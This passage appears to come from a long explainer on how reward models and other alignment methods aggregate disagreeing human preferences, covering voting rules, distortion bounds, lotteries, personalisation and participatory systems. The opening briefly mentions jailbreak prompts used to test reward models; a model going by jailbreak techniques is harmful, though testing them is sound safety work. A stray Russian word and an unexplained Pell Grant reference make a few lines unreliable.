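Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest reply, and in the other half the more harmless one. The researchers did not label which standard applied to which comparison when training the combined models. They then used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, to check how often a reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one. They also measured how often its scores matched annotators' choices of the more helpful reply to an ordinary prompt.

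| Reward model | Trained on | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, average score | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious score | both | **13.4%** | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on both kinds of data fell between the other two. A harmful reply to a jailbreak is often very helpful in a narrow sense, and a single score lets that helpfulness offset the harm. The distributional model did worse than the standard one when the researchers used its average score, but better when they used a cautious score, the 1st percentile of its distribution. A reply that rates highly by one standard and very poorly by the other then gets a low score, although nobody specifies the two standards in training.

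The method also detected the mixture. The researchers calculated the share of variation in scores that came from the answers themselves rather than from hidden context. In the bell-curve version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the data lowered the share in both versions, but their figures differ too much for either to serve as an absolute measure of disagreement.

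These 2023 results concern only reward models, since the researchers did not train chatbots with them. The cautious score suits safety questions, where one serious objection may be enough reason to avoid a reply. But on a political question, it would penalise almost any answer with a definite view. Researchers have since moved from measuring disagreement to accounting for it in training, for example by using several reward models for different groups of people.

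### How an answer that everyone prefers can score lower

If each answer's score can be set independently, training always respects unanimity. When everyone prefers *y* to *z*, *y* wins every comparison with *z* and beats each other answer at least as often as *z* does, so its average win rate is higher. But a real reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates all its scores from shared parameters. Changing a parameter to fit one comparison also changes the predictions for others.

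Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this is enough to violate unanimity. They studied linear reward models, which score each answer by a weighted sum of its numerical features. Engineers can build a reward model in a similar way, by keeping the features from an existing language model and training only the weights.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a single annotator and three answers. Suppose that each answer has some amount of detail and some amount of tact, and that the annotator values tact ten times as much. The model's two weights are limited in size, so that their squares add up to 1. The best fit gives detail a weight of about 0.998 and tact about 0.055:

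| Answer | Detail | Tact | Annotator's value (0.1 × detail + tact) | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.90 |

The only annotator prefers Z to Y, but the model scores Y higher. Two of the three comparisons involve X, which has far more detail than the other answers. The model puts nearly all its weight on detail, so it predicts both with confidence. To rank Z above Y, it would have to give tact at least as much weight as detail, and its predictions for the two comparisons with X would worsen by more than its prediction for the third improved. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the limit on the weights as a budget that goes mostly to directions that are common in the data or in which answers differ a lot.

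With several annotators, no explicit limit on the scores is needed. If two groups disagree about a comparison, a large gap between the scores makes the model's prediction confidently wrong for one group, so the disagreement keeps the scores close together. Ge and colleagues constructed a case with two groups and six answers in which everyone prefers one answer to another, but the best-fitting linear model ranks the two in the opposite order. Their proof covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide range of others.

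Hollender and Kraiczy found the same failure in more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree. Their construction for polynomials needs only three voters, but the number of answers grows with the degree, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. They also found the failure in neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the parameters have a suitable limit.

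These proofs show that a failure can occur, but they reveal little about how often it does. Large reward models are far more flexible than the ones in the proofs, and engineers often train the features as well as the weights. Large groups of annotators also rarely agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the problem more relevant when the voters are principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each of which gives a ranking of the possible replies. With only a few principles, one reply can easily be better than another on all of them, and a developer would not want the better reply to get the lower score.

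One remedy is to change the rule. Ge and colleagues consider only the answers that a linear model can put first without contradicting any unanimous preference, and rank first the one that wins the most majority contests. They fill the remaining places in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy instead keep ordinary training and change the data. For linear models they restore unanimity, under further assumptions, when the comparisons point equally in all directions and the answers in each pair are equally far apart. Such a dataset is idealised, but the result suggests that developers could choose or reweight comparisons to help restore unanimity. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines a third approach, relaxing the linear model to meet such requirements, and the drawbacks of doing so.

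### Richer features and cycles

Features also determine which disagreements a reward model can represent. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) divide a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. Avoidable loss is the loss the model could avoid if it knew exactly what share of people prefer each answer in every pair. *Embedding loss* arises when two different answers have identical features, so the model must give them the same score. *Agreement cost* arises when the model can distinguish the answers but no set of scores fits people's combined preferences.

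In their example, two thirds of people prefer the first of three answers to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. These preferences form a Condorcet cycle. Two yes-or-no features describe the answers. The first answer has only feature one, the second only feature two, and the third both. A model that uses only feature one cannot distinguish the first answer from the third, so it predicts an even split between them, an error called embedding loss.

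A model that uses both features can give each answer its own score. To fit a two-thirds majority, the winner's score must exceed the loser's by ln 2, or about 0.69. The first answer would then have to score 0.69 above the second, the second 0.69 above the third, and the third 0.69 above the first, which no set of scores can satisfy. The model minimizes its loss by scoring all three equally, so its total loss is the same as before, but all of it is now agreement cost.

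Dong and colleagues prove that, as features become richer, a lower bound on the first part falls and a lower bound on the second rises. An ideal learner could ignore the additional features, so the best achievable total should never get worse. But in their experiments, on synthetic data and three real datasets of people's opinions of jokes, sushi and chatbot replies, the total was often lowest with a moderate number of features. The same division applies to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

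A developer whose reward model fits badly might therefore add features or collect more data, but neither would help if the cause were a cycle in the preferences. Other methods avoid the single score and can, for example, mix several answers when there is a cycle.

### Labels reduced to the majority's

Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent systems discard some of the disagreement before training. Several annotators judge the same pair of replies, and the developers keep only the majority's choice, so a 60% majority produces the same label as a unanimous vote.

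Training on these labels replaces the Borda count with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. In the 60/40 example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first. A still wins if C is removed or more copies of B are added. An answer that beats every rival by majority always comes first under this rule, provided the model can give each answer its own score. When majorities form a cycle, there is no such answer, and adding copies can still change the result.

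Shared parameters also cause problems with majority labels. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear model trained on these labels reproduces the majority's ranking of all the answers whenever some linear model can. But they also prove that no linear rule based only on majority verdicts can guarantee that one answer ranks above another whenever everyone prefers it. Sometimes no setting of the parameters fits every verdict, so the model has to reverse at least one. Because the labels do not distinguish a 51% majority from a unanimous one, the reversed verdict may be one on which everyone agreed.

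Majority labels are even worse for the students who need the Pell Grant, because they remove the original data's record that one user in five wanted the information and show only that users do not want it.

### Compromise and blandness

The Borda count is defensible. In the 60/40 example, B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40% of people. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broadly acceptable options over those with narrower but stronger support. If a public chatbot has to give everyone the same answer, it might be reasonable to choose one that few people strongly dislike.

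The opposing criticism, which Halpern and colleagues call the classic critique, is that the rule favors bland answers. A distinctive answer that some people love and others hate loses many comparisons to an answer that everyone finds tolerable. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' simulations, a safe answer is worth 0.7 to everyone, and another answer is worth 1.8 to half the people and nothing to the rest. The второй answer is worth more on average (0.9), but its Borda score is only 0.5, compared with 0.8 for the safe answer. The reward model they trained followed the Borda scores closely. The safe answer may well be the right choice for a question about medication, but it probably isn't for a request to write a poem, since readers who dislike one poem can ask for another.

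Comparisons alone cannot show which answer is best for the group. If the 60% value A at 10 and B at 5, and the 40% value A at 0 and B at 2, then A is worth 6 on average and B 3.8, so the majority's favourite is better for the group. If A's values stay the same but the 60% value B at 9 and the 40% value it at 10, B is worth 9.4 on average and is the better choice. Each group ranks the answers the same way in both cases, so the comparisons are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always identify the answer with the highest average value, and later work has measured how much this can reduce welfare.

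The case for B as a compromise also depends on what C is. If C is a real alternative, the fact that 40% of people rank A below it shows something about how much they dislike A. But if C is just B with a clumsy sentence added, their ranking shows little more than that they prefer B to A. The reward model gives B the same score in both cases.

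## Training methods that keep disagreement in view

Suppose a third of a chatbot's users would gain 5 units of utility if it gave answer *y* instead of answer *z*, and the other two thirds would lose 1.1 units. If all of them compare the two answers, and the Bradley–Terry formula describes their choices, those who gain pick *y* 99.3% of the time and those who lose pick it 25% of the time. Overall, *y* is picked 49.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected if everyone were indifferent. Yet giving *y* instead of *z* would raise average utility by 0.93 units.

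The vote doesn't reflect this gain because the logistic curve flattens out. Someone who gains 1.1 units already picks the better answer 75% of the time, so another 3.9 units raises that figure by only 24 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues explain that vote shares can hide differences in welfare this way, even with only two answers, unless the probability of a choice rises linearly with the difference in utility. Some researchers have looked for rules that limit the loss of welfare. Others ask annotators for more information, or stop giving everyone the same answer.

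### How much welfare a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can get. The *distortion* of a rule is the average utility of the best answer divided by the average utility that the rule achieves, in the population where this ratio is highest. A rule with a distortion of 4 always achieves at least a quarter of the best answer's average utility.

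In their model, each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and she picks *y* over *z* with probability

σ(β(u(y) − u(z)))

where σ is the logistic function. The number β measures how consistently people choose, so a higher β means less noise. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

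Ordinary reward training ranks answers by their Borda count. Its distortion is at most the square of this number. When β is large, its distortion is at least about β, which is twice the best possible.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
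| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Noisy choices help votes reflect how strongly people feel. When β is 1, the share of people who pick an answer rises almost linearly with its utility, so the votes measure welfare well, though a developer needs more of them to estimate the shares. When β is 10, people who care a little and people who care a lot choose in nearly the same way. If people always picked the answer they preferred, the votes would contain no information about strength of feeling, and the distortion of the Borda count would be infinite.

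The lower limit comes from populations like this one, where β is 5. One special answer is worth 1 to about 2.5% of people and nothing to everyone else. Each of the other answers is worth 0.01 to everyone else and nothing to the 2.5%. Every pair of answers then splits the vote evenly. The special answer is worth about 0.025 on average and the others about 0.01, but no rule can identify the special answer from the votes. With many answers, a guess will almost certainly be wrong.

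These limits also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to users' votes. In the worst case, another model on the list could be about β times as useful to the average user as the top-ranked model.

RLHF can do much worse once engineers add the usual penalty for drifting from the model's earlier behaviour. Suppose that β is 10 and that there are three answers:

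| Answer | Worth to 999 people in 1,000 | Worth to the other person | Share of votes against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.06% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.10% |
| C | 1 | 0 | – |

If C appears in the data several thousand times as often as A or B, the reward model scores B above A, because B loses to C slightly less often than A does. If the chatbot hardly ever produces C, and the penalty keeps it from learning to, training then moves it from A towards B, even though B is worth a hundredth as much on average. Gölz and colleagues prove that in such cases the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

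Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that the problem comes from a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the chatbot gives. They analyse a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards. When the two sets of answers have the same distribution, this method's distortion is at most proportional to β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. When they differ, distortion grows with the mismatch, but only moderately unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers who collect fresh comparisons of their own model's replies should therefore be fairly safe from the exponential case, while those who reuse comparisons of another model's replies have more reason to worry. The limits in both papers are mathematical proofs, not estimates of how much welfare existing chatbots lose.

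### Lotteries over answers

When majorities form a cycle, any single answer loses to some other answer by majority vote. A *maximal lottery* avoids this by giving each answer a probability. Comparing two lotteries means drawing one answer from each and asking a randomly chosen person which she prefers. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery would beat it more often than lose to it.

Take a club of 100 people who are choosing a holiday. Sixty prefer the lake to the mountains, 70 prefer the mountains to the city, and 60 prefer the city to the lake. The majorities are therefore 20, 40 and 20 votes. The maximal lottery gives the lake a probability of 50% and the mountains and the city 25% each:

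| Rival | When the lottery draws the lake (50%) | The mountains (25%) | The city (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 0 | −20 | +20 | 0 |
| Mountains | +20 | 0 | −40 | 0 |
| City | −20 | +40 | 0 | 0 |

Each figure is the margin by which voters prefer the drawn destination to the rival. The lottery ties with each of the three destinations, so it also ties with any mixture of them. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The lake gets the highest probability because the mountains beat the city by the largest margin.

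*Nash learning from human feedback* applies this idea to language models. Engineers first train a model that takes two replies and predicts what share of people would prefer the first, which avoids reducing each reply to a single score. The language model then competes against versions of itself and is rewarded when the first model predicts that people would prefer its reply. The goal is an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that, over all statements up to a fixed length, this equilibrium is the maximal lottery. In practice, engineers add the usual penalty for drift, which changes the result somewhat.

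Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the lowest possible distortion, with or without that penalty. The lottery at least ties in votes with every alternative, including the one that is best for welfare, even though nobody knows which one that is. The proof therefore converts votes into welfare only once, and each conversion multiplies the upper limit by the lower limit. The proof for the Borda count converts twice, so its upper limit is the square of the lower limit.

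The lottery mixes answers only when there is no answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. If 60% of people prefer one answer to every alternative, the chatbot always gives that answer. But if majority preferences form a cycle, two sisters who separately ask whether to tell their dying father his prognosis might get different advice, one to tell him and the other to keep quiet. That seems a strange way to answer a moral question, but a fixed answer would be arbitrary too, because a majority would prefer something else. I find this argument convincing for advice, where a chatbot can also present several views and let the sisters decide. It is weaker for a decision such as who gets a kidney, because the patient who loses will want a reason, and the software cannot give both patients the organ.

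Maximal lotteries also do little for minorities. In the opening example, *z* wins by 50.2% to 49.8%, so the lottery always selects *z*, and the third of users who would gain 5 units from *y* never see it. Adding exact copies of an answer cannot change the lottery's outcome, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can, no matter how similar they are.

### Asking each annotator for more

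Asking each person twice can distinguish an indifferent population from one split into two opposed camps, which a single comparison cannot do. If everyone is indifferent and answers independently each time, a person's two answers match half the time. In the opening example, they would match about 75% of the time.

Repeating the same question still does not reveal total welfare. Two equal camps, one gaining 1.7 units from *y* and the other losing 1.7, would also produce a nearly even vote and matching answers about 75% of the time, but their gains and losses cancel out. People also remember their earlier answers, which can influence their later ones. Researchers have therefore studied models in which each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, so that her choices in two different comparisons depend on the same weights. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons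 per annotator are enough, under mild structural conditions, to recover how these weights are distributed across the population. A developer could then maximise the sum of utilities, their product or any other social welfare function.

Another option is to show each person three answers and ask for the best. The choice shows that the same person prefers one answer to both of the others, which comparisons from two different people would not show. Halpern and colleagues report that this identifies the distribution of utilities almost completely, again under structural conditions. They also mention that the time people take to choose carries some information about how strongly they feel.

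These results are theorems, and real annotators may not fit the models. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower limit still holds when each person makes many comparisons, if the rule rarely selects an answer that loses to every other answer by majority vote. Their proof uses a population much like the one with the special answer, adjusted so that this answer narrowly loses every vote. For that population, a developer must either accept the limit or give people an answer that a majority rejects in every comparison, on the grounds that a few people care about it a great deal. Those few would also gain by exaggerating how much they care.

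### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, keep one comparison per question and a single reward model, and change only the loss. Ordinary training adjusts the scores to predict vote shares. The sign estimator counts how often the reward model gives the higher score to the reply that the annotator picked, and chooses the scores *r* that maximise

Σ v · sign(r(y) − r(z))

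where *v* is 1 if the annotator picked *y* and −1 if she picked *z*. With enough data, the reward model sides with the majority on every pair if it can. If it cannot, it overrules the majorities whose margins add up to the least.

Siding with the majority maximises average utility if preferences are symmetric around their average. For example, if people gain 1 unit on average, as many of them must gain 4 as lose 2. Many economic models assume this symmetry. Even then, ordinary training can get the ranking wrong, because it gives less weight to people who choose consistently. When the differences between replies follow a bell curve, each person's weight is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is her probability of picking the first reply. The weight is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and about 0.01 for someone who makes the same choice 99 times in 100. Aouad and colleagues' formula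 implies that a person's influence levels off as her preference grows, because her weight shrinks about as fast as the preference grows. This is milder than their conclusion that training ignores people with extremely strong preferences.

The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 "digital twins", simulated people based on real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one reply to another, for 43,834 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data. From these estimates the researchers calculated each twin's utility function and the true average across twins. They then simulated choices and trained reward models on them. With 200,000 comparisons, the ordinary reward model's weights pointed 63 degrees away from the true average, compared with 41 degrees for the sign estimator's. The ordinary model ranked about 13% of pairs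 differently from the true average, and the sign estimator reduced this to under 8%.

The twins' preferences were not perfectly symmetric, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from that assumption. But a language model supplied the preferences, and the experiment compared reward models, not chatbots trained with them. The method also needs a lot of data, since halving the error in the angle takes roughly eight times as many comparisons.

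The sign estimator does not solve the problem of lopsided preferences, where a minority has far more at stake than the majority. Aouad and colleagues criticise ordinary training with an example in which 70% of users gain 1 unit from an answer and 30% lose a large amount. The answer gets more than 51% of the votes however large that loss is, so the sign estimator would also rank it first. The students who need the Pell Grant are a similar minority.

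### Serving the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 to protect such minorities. It first sorts annotators into a fixed number of groups, using only their choices. The algorithm starts with a rough reward model for each group, assigns annotators to the groups whose models best predict their choices, refits the models, and repeats. Engineers then train the language model to maximise the expected reward of whichever group has the lowest:

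maximise over policies: the minimum over groups *g* of E[r_g(y)]

This rule protects people who would lose from a policy, even if they are a majority or have little at stake. In the opening example, if everyone gets 0 from *z*, the rule rejects *y* because two thirds of users would fall to −1.1, although the others would gain 5. The result also depends on the zero point of each group's rewards. A Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 100 to all of one group's rewards would fit its choices equally well, but the group would then probably never count as the worst off. The developer therefore has to choose a common baseline, such as the replies of the existing chatbot.

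The result also depends on how developers draw the groups. Suppose a technical explanation is worth 4 to Ann and Cara, who are engineers, and nothing to Ben and Dev, who are not. A plain explanation is worth 1 to all four. Ann and Ben are young, and Cara and Dev are old. If the developer groups them by age, the technical explanation gives each group an average of 2, so it wins. If the developer groups them by profession, the technical explanation gives the non-engineers nothing, so the plain explanation wins.

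Sorting people by their choices avoids relying on age or profession, but someone still has to set the number of groups. Aouad and colleagues sorted their digital twins this way to estimate average utility. Two groups gave better estimates than ordinary training, but three or five did worse than two, perhaps because each group had too little data. The sign estimator did better than all of them without knowing who had made which comparison.

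Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest a less extreme form of protection. The developer maximises total welfare but limits how much any person or group may lose. The tightest limit that some policy can meet gives the worst-off rule, and looser limits give more weight to everyone else's gains. The developer still has to choose groups and a baseline, but a small group can no longer block every improvement that leaves it slightly worse off.

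### Several reward models at once

A developer can also keep several reward models without merging them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2025 paper by Halpern and three colleagues, describes a method that fits a small set of weighted reward models, so that the weighted share of models preferring one reply to another matches the share of people who prefer it. The method doesn't require sorting annotators into groups.

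In the earlier example, 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A single Bradley–Terry model got all three pairwise shares wrong. Two reward models, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, reproduce them exactly. Three equally weighted models can reproduce the cycle among Ann, Ben and Cara.

The chatbot could pick one of the models at random for each conversation, so a view held by 40% of people would guide about 40% of its answers. Under a maximal lottery, that view would never appear if the other 60% agreed on a single answer. The chatbot could also show answers from several models side by side, or use the model that best matches what a user says she wants.

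However, the models may not resemble real people. Suppose half of the annotators like short replies and half like long ones, and half like formal replies and half casual ones. We can't tell from these shares whether the people who like short replies also like casual ones. A set of models could match both shares if one represented a taste for short, formal replies and another a taste for long, casual ones, even if no annotator had either combination. The method also matches how many people are on each side, not how much they care, so it does not solve the problem in the opening example.

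### Different answers for different people

*Personalisation* methods go further and learn a reward function for each user. Training a separate model for each person would take too much data, so most methods assume that people differ along a few shared dimensions. For example, a model might score replies for detail and warmth, and estimate from a few comparisons how much a new user values each. Engineers then adapt a shared language model to that user by adding a small set of parameters.

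With personalisation, a user who wants short answers can have them without imposing them on anyone else, and has little to gain from lying about that preference. But Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. They cite calls for limits on it.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, adapt answers to groups of users, such as those with a certain account setting. The gain can be large. If half of users value only the first of two answers and half value only the second, every fixed lottery between the two answers has an average value of 0.5, but a chatbot that can tell the two kinds of user apart achieves 1.

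One user may be a nurse, a parent and a beginner in French, but she can receive only one lottery over answers. Training a separate policy for every combination of 20 such groups could require about a million policies. The algorithm instead keeps one lottery for each group and combines the lotteries of a user's groups when she arrives. In one version, it asks her to compare an answer drawn from this combination with another chosen at random, and uses her choice to update all of her groups' lotteries. Brodkey and colleagues prove that each group gets the best distortion guarantee that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population. The guarantee is even better for groups whose members mostly share a favourite answer.

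One test of the algorithm used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. With Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, so it got about 78% of the welfare that the best single lottery for that group would have provided. With the new algorithm, the worst-served group's average distortion was 1.08, so it got about 93%. A second test, which also didn't involve training a chatbot, used a language model's ratings of six answers to one question, and the algorithm again lowered distortion in every group.

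Personalising a model to each user works for coffee, because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else. The same goes for many chatbot requests, such as those for recipes or explanations of grammar. But helping a user hide income from the tax office or write fake reviews of a rival's restaurant harms other people, and an assistant that gave each user what he wanted would be favouring him over them. Kidney allocation can't be personalised, because each kidney goes to only one patient. Models of what individuals want can still be useful there if a system uses their predictions as votes on a shared decision.

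## A separate model for each person, combined afterwards

A system can learn about each member of a group separately and still make one decision for everyone. It fits a model to each person's answers, then for each new decision it predicts how each person would rank the options and counts those predictions as votes. Someone has to choose a rule for combining the votes, which isn't required when training a pooled reward model. Personalised reward models don't combine predictions across people, because each user gets her own answer.

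### Driving dilemmas

The Moral Machine website asked visitors to choose between two outcomes in dilemmas such as this one: a self-driving car's brakes fail, and it can either hit the people on a crossing or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers. Each session had 13 dilemmas. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each, to build a system that decides new dilemmas.

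The system describes an outcome by 23 features. They include whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each of 20 types, such as girls, elderly men, female doctors and dogs. A voter's model is a list of 23 weights, *β*. The value of an outcome *x* is β·x, the sum of its features multiplied by their weights, and the probability that the voter picks *x* over *z* is

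Φ(β·x − β·z)

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. This is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry. Training fits each voter's weights to that voter's own answers.

A car in an emergency has no time to evaluate 1.3 million models, so Noothigattu and colleagues average everyone's weights in advance. In a new dilemma, the car uses the averaged weights to calculate the value of each outcome and picks the outcome with the highest value. They intend this method only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the accident has failed and the law does not determine what the car should do.

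This last step does not seem to involve a voting rule, and the paper's main theorem explains why. The averaged model describes an imaginary population whose opinions scatter evenly around one set of weights. If *x* has a higher value than *z*, every ranking with *x* above *z* is at least as common in that population as the same ranking with the two swapped. Any voting rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never harms an option for rising in someone's ranking, will therefore put the highest-valued option first or tied for first. The Borda count, the Copeland rule and a simple count of first choices all do this. Under Borda and Copeland, removing a losing option also never changes the winner for this population.

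The voting rules agree only because averaging has already removed the disagreements that divide them. Real majorities can form a cycle, but those of the imaginary population cannot. Averaging is also a way of combining wishes, and it gives more influence to people with larger weights. Suppose a car can save either two people crossing on red or one person crossing on green:

| | Weight of a life | Weight of crossing legally | Saving two on red | Saving one on green | Chance of choosing the two |
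|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 84% |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 84% |
| Cara | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 0.1% |
| Averaged weights | 2 | 2.33 | 4 | 4.33 | 37% |

If the three models vote, the two people get 56% support on average and the car saves them, but if the models' weights are averaged, it saves the one person. Cara's large weight may mean that she feels strongly about the law, or only that she answered consistently.

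Such reversals were rare in the Moral Machine data. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model agreed with a Borda count of the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. These figures measure how little the averaging changes, not whether the individual models were right about the voters. Nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted on those dilemmas.

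The researchers could check the individual models only with simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. With ten features and 30 comparisons per voter, the learned models elected the right winner 84.3% of the time. With 20 features, the figure fell to 74.6%. For each real voter, the system had to estimate 23 weights from about 14 answers. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that this may be too few. They point to later work that predicted people's answers better by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution. This makes each model less individual, because it also learns from other people's answers.

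### Sharing out donated food

Shops and caterers in Pittsburgh call the charity 412 Food Rescue when they have food about to expire. A dispatcher chooses a food pantry, shelter or other organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. Dispatchers tended to choose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the organisations were getting 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the neighbourhoods that need the food most may get less of it.

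Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year helping people involved in the charity to build models of how they would make this choice. The 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. Each began by comparing 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in factors such as travel time, poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. These comparisons trained a model of the person's choices. Most participants then wrote their own scoring rule, and 13 made another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain the learned model. Finally, a researcher showed them graphs of the learned model and the scoring rule, went through the cases where the two disagreed, and asked which one represented them better.

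Of the 15 people who reached this stage, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. Lee and colleagues tested 14 of them on 50 new comparisons. On average, the learned models matched people's answers 83% of the time and the written rules 78%, but one volunteer's learned model matched only 56% of the time, barely better than chance.

When a donation comes in, every model ranks the eligible organisations and a Borda count adds up the rankings. All but one of the participants thought influence should depend on a person's role, and the average of their proposals gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Each staff member therefore has about 15 votes in 100, and each person from a recipient organisation has three. A dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations, with each group's average ranking, and makes the final choice.

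The researchers tested the system by replaying 1,760 donations from 2018:

| | Dispatchers | Models' vote |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 is equal, 100 is most unequal) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

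The vote would have sent more food to poor areas and spread it more evenly, without longer drives. But choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index, 32, so some of the gain in equality may come from no longer relying on dispatchers' memories. Lee and colleagues did not compare the vote with a rule written by the staff alone, so we can't tell how much the other 20 participants contributed.

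The evidence on perceived fairness comes from interviews, in which all the participants said that the charity's openness to several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy. There was no control group, and the participants may well have thought highly of the algorithm because they had spent hours building it with friendly researchers. One donor said he considered it fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. A volunteer also called it fair, but she trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. Separate models make such disagreements visible. The staff also found that volunteers minded long drives less than the staff had assumed.

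Lee and colleagues doubt that anyone could gain by misreporting, because each model votes on many donations that its owner can't predict. This is convincing for a lie meant to win one particular delivery, but it is easier to gain from a lasting bias in what one reports. A pantry in a very poor district gains whenever the group puts more weight on poverty, so it has a reason to exaggerate the weight it gives to poverty itself, though with three votes in 100 it probably could not gain much.

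### Agents that argue for people

A model that only ranks options needs people to supply them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) gave each person a language-model agent that can also propose and argue. The agent interviews the person and then joins a discussion with other people's agents. A separate agent drafts a policy and revises it after each round. AI mediators also draft texts for groups, but the people in those groups usually speak for themselves.

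The researchers first tried this with simulated people, in 1,000 discussions of how to govern large swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The simulated people were easily satisfied with general wording, so the researchers gave the agents a budget to divide among four priorities, where more money for one meant less for another. On privacy, for example, these included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data.

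In 5,947 of these budget discussions, the researchers randomly varied the instructions to each agent and measured how close the final budget came to what its person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ Σ |pₖ − gₖ|

Here *p* is the percentage the person would give to priority *k*, and *g* is the percentage the group gave it. If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

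Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. They also had more influence if they spoke later in the round or stated exact figures. Exaggerated figures worked better than none, but worse than honest ones. Telling an agent to argue from logic or from personal stories made no significant difference. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those running on Mistral Large had the least. People who could afford a better model, or who knew how to instruct one, might therefore get more of what they wanted.

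The researchers then ran a preregistered study with 746 people in the United States. Each person went through three processes in random order, on randomly chosen topics. In one, an agent represented them. In another, they took part directly in a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone, using that interview and four invented ones. When participants rated the three side by side, direct participation averaged 7.6 out of 10, representation by an agent 6.9 and the single model 6.1.

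The next table shows how far the first two processes outscored the single model, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Agents | Direct participation | Share of the gap closed by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Side-by-side rating | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

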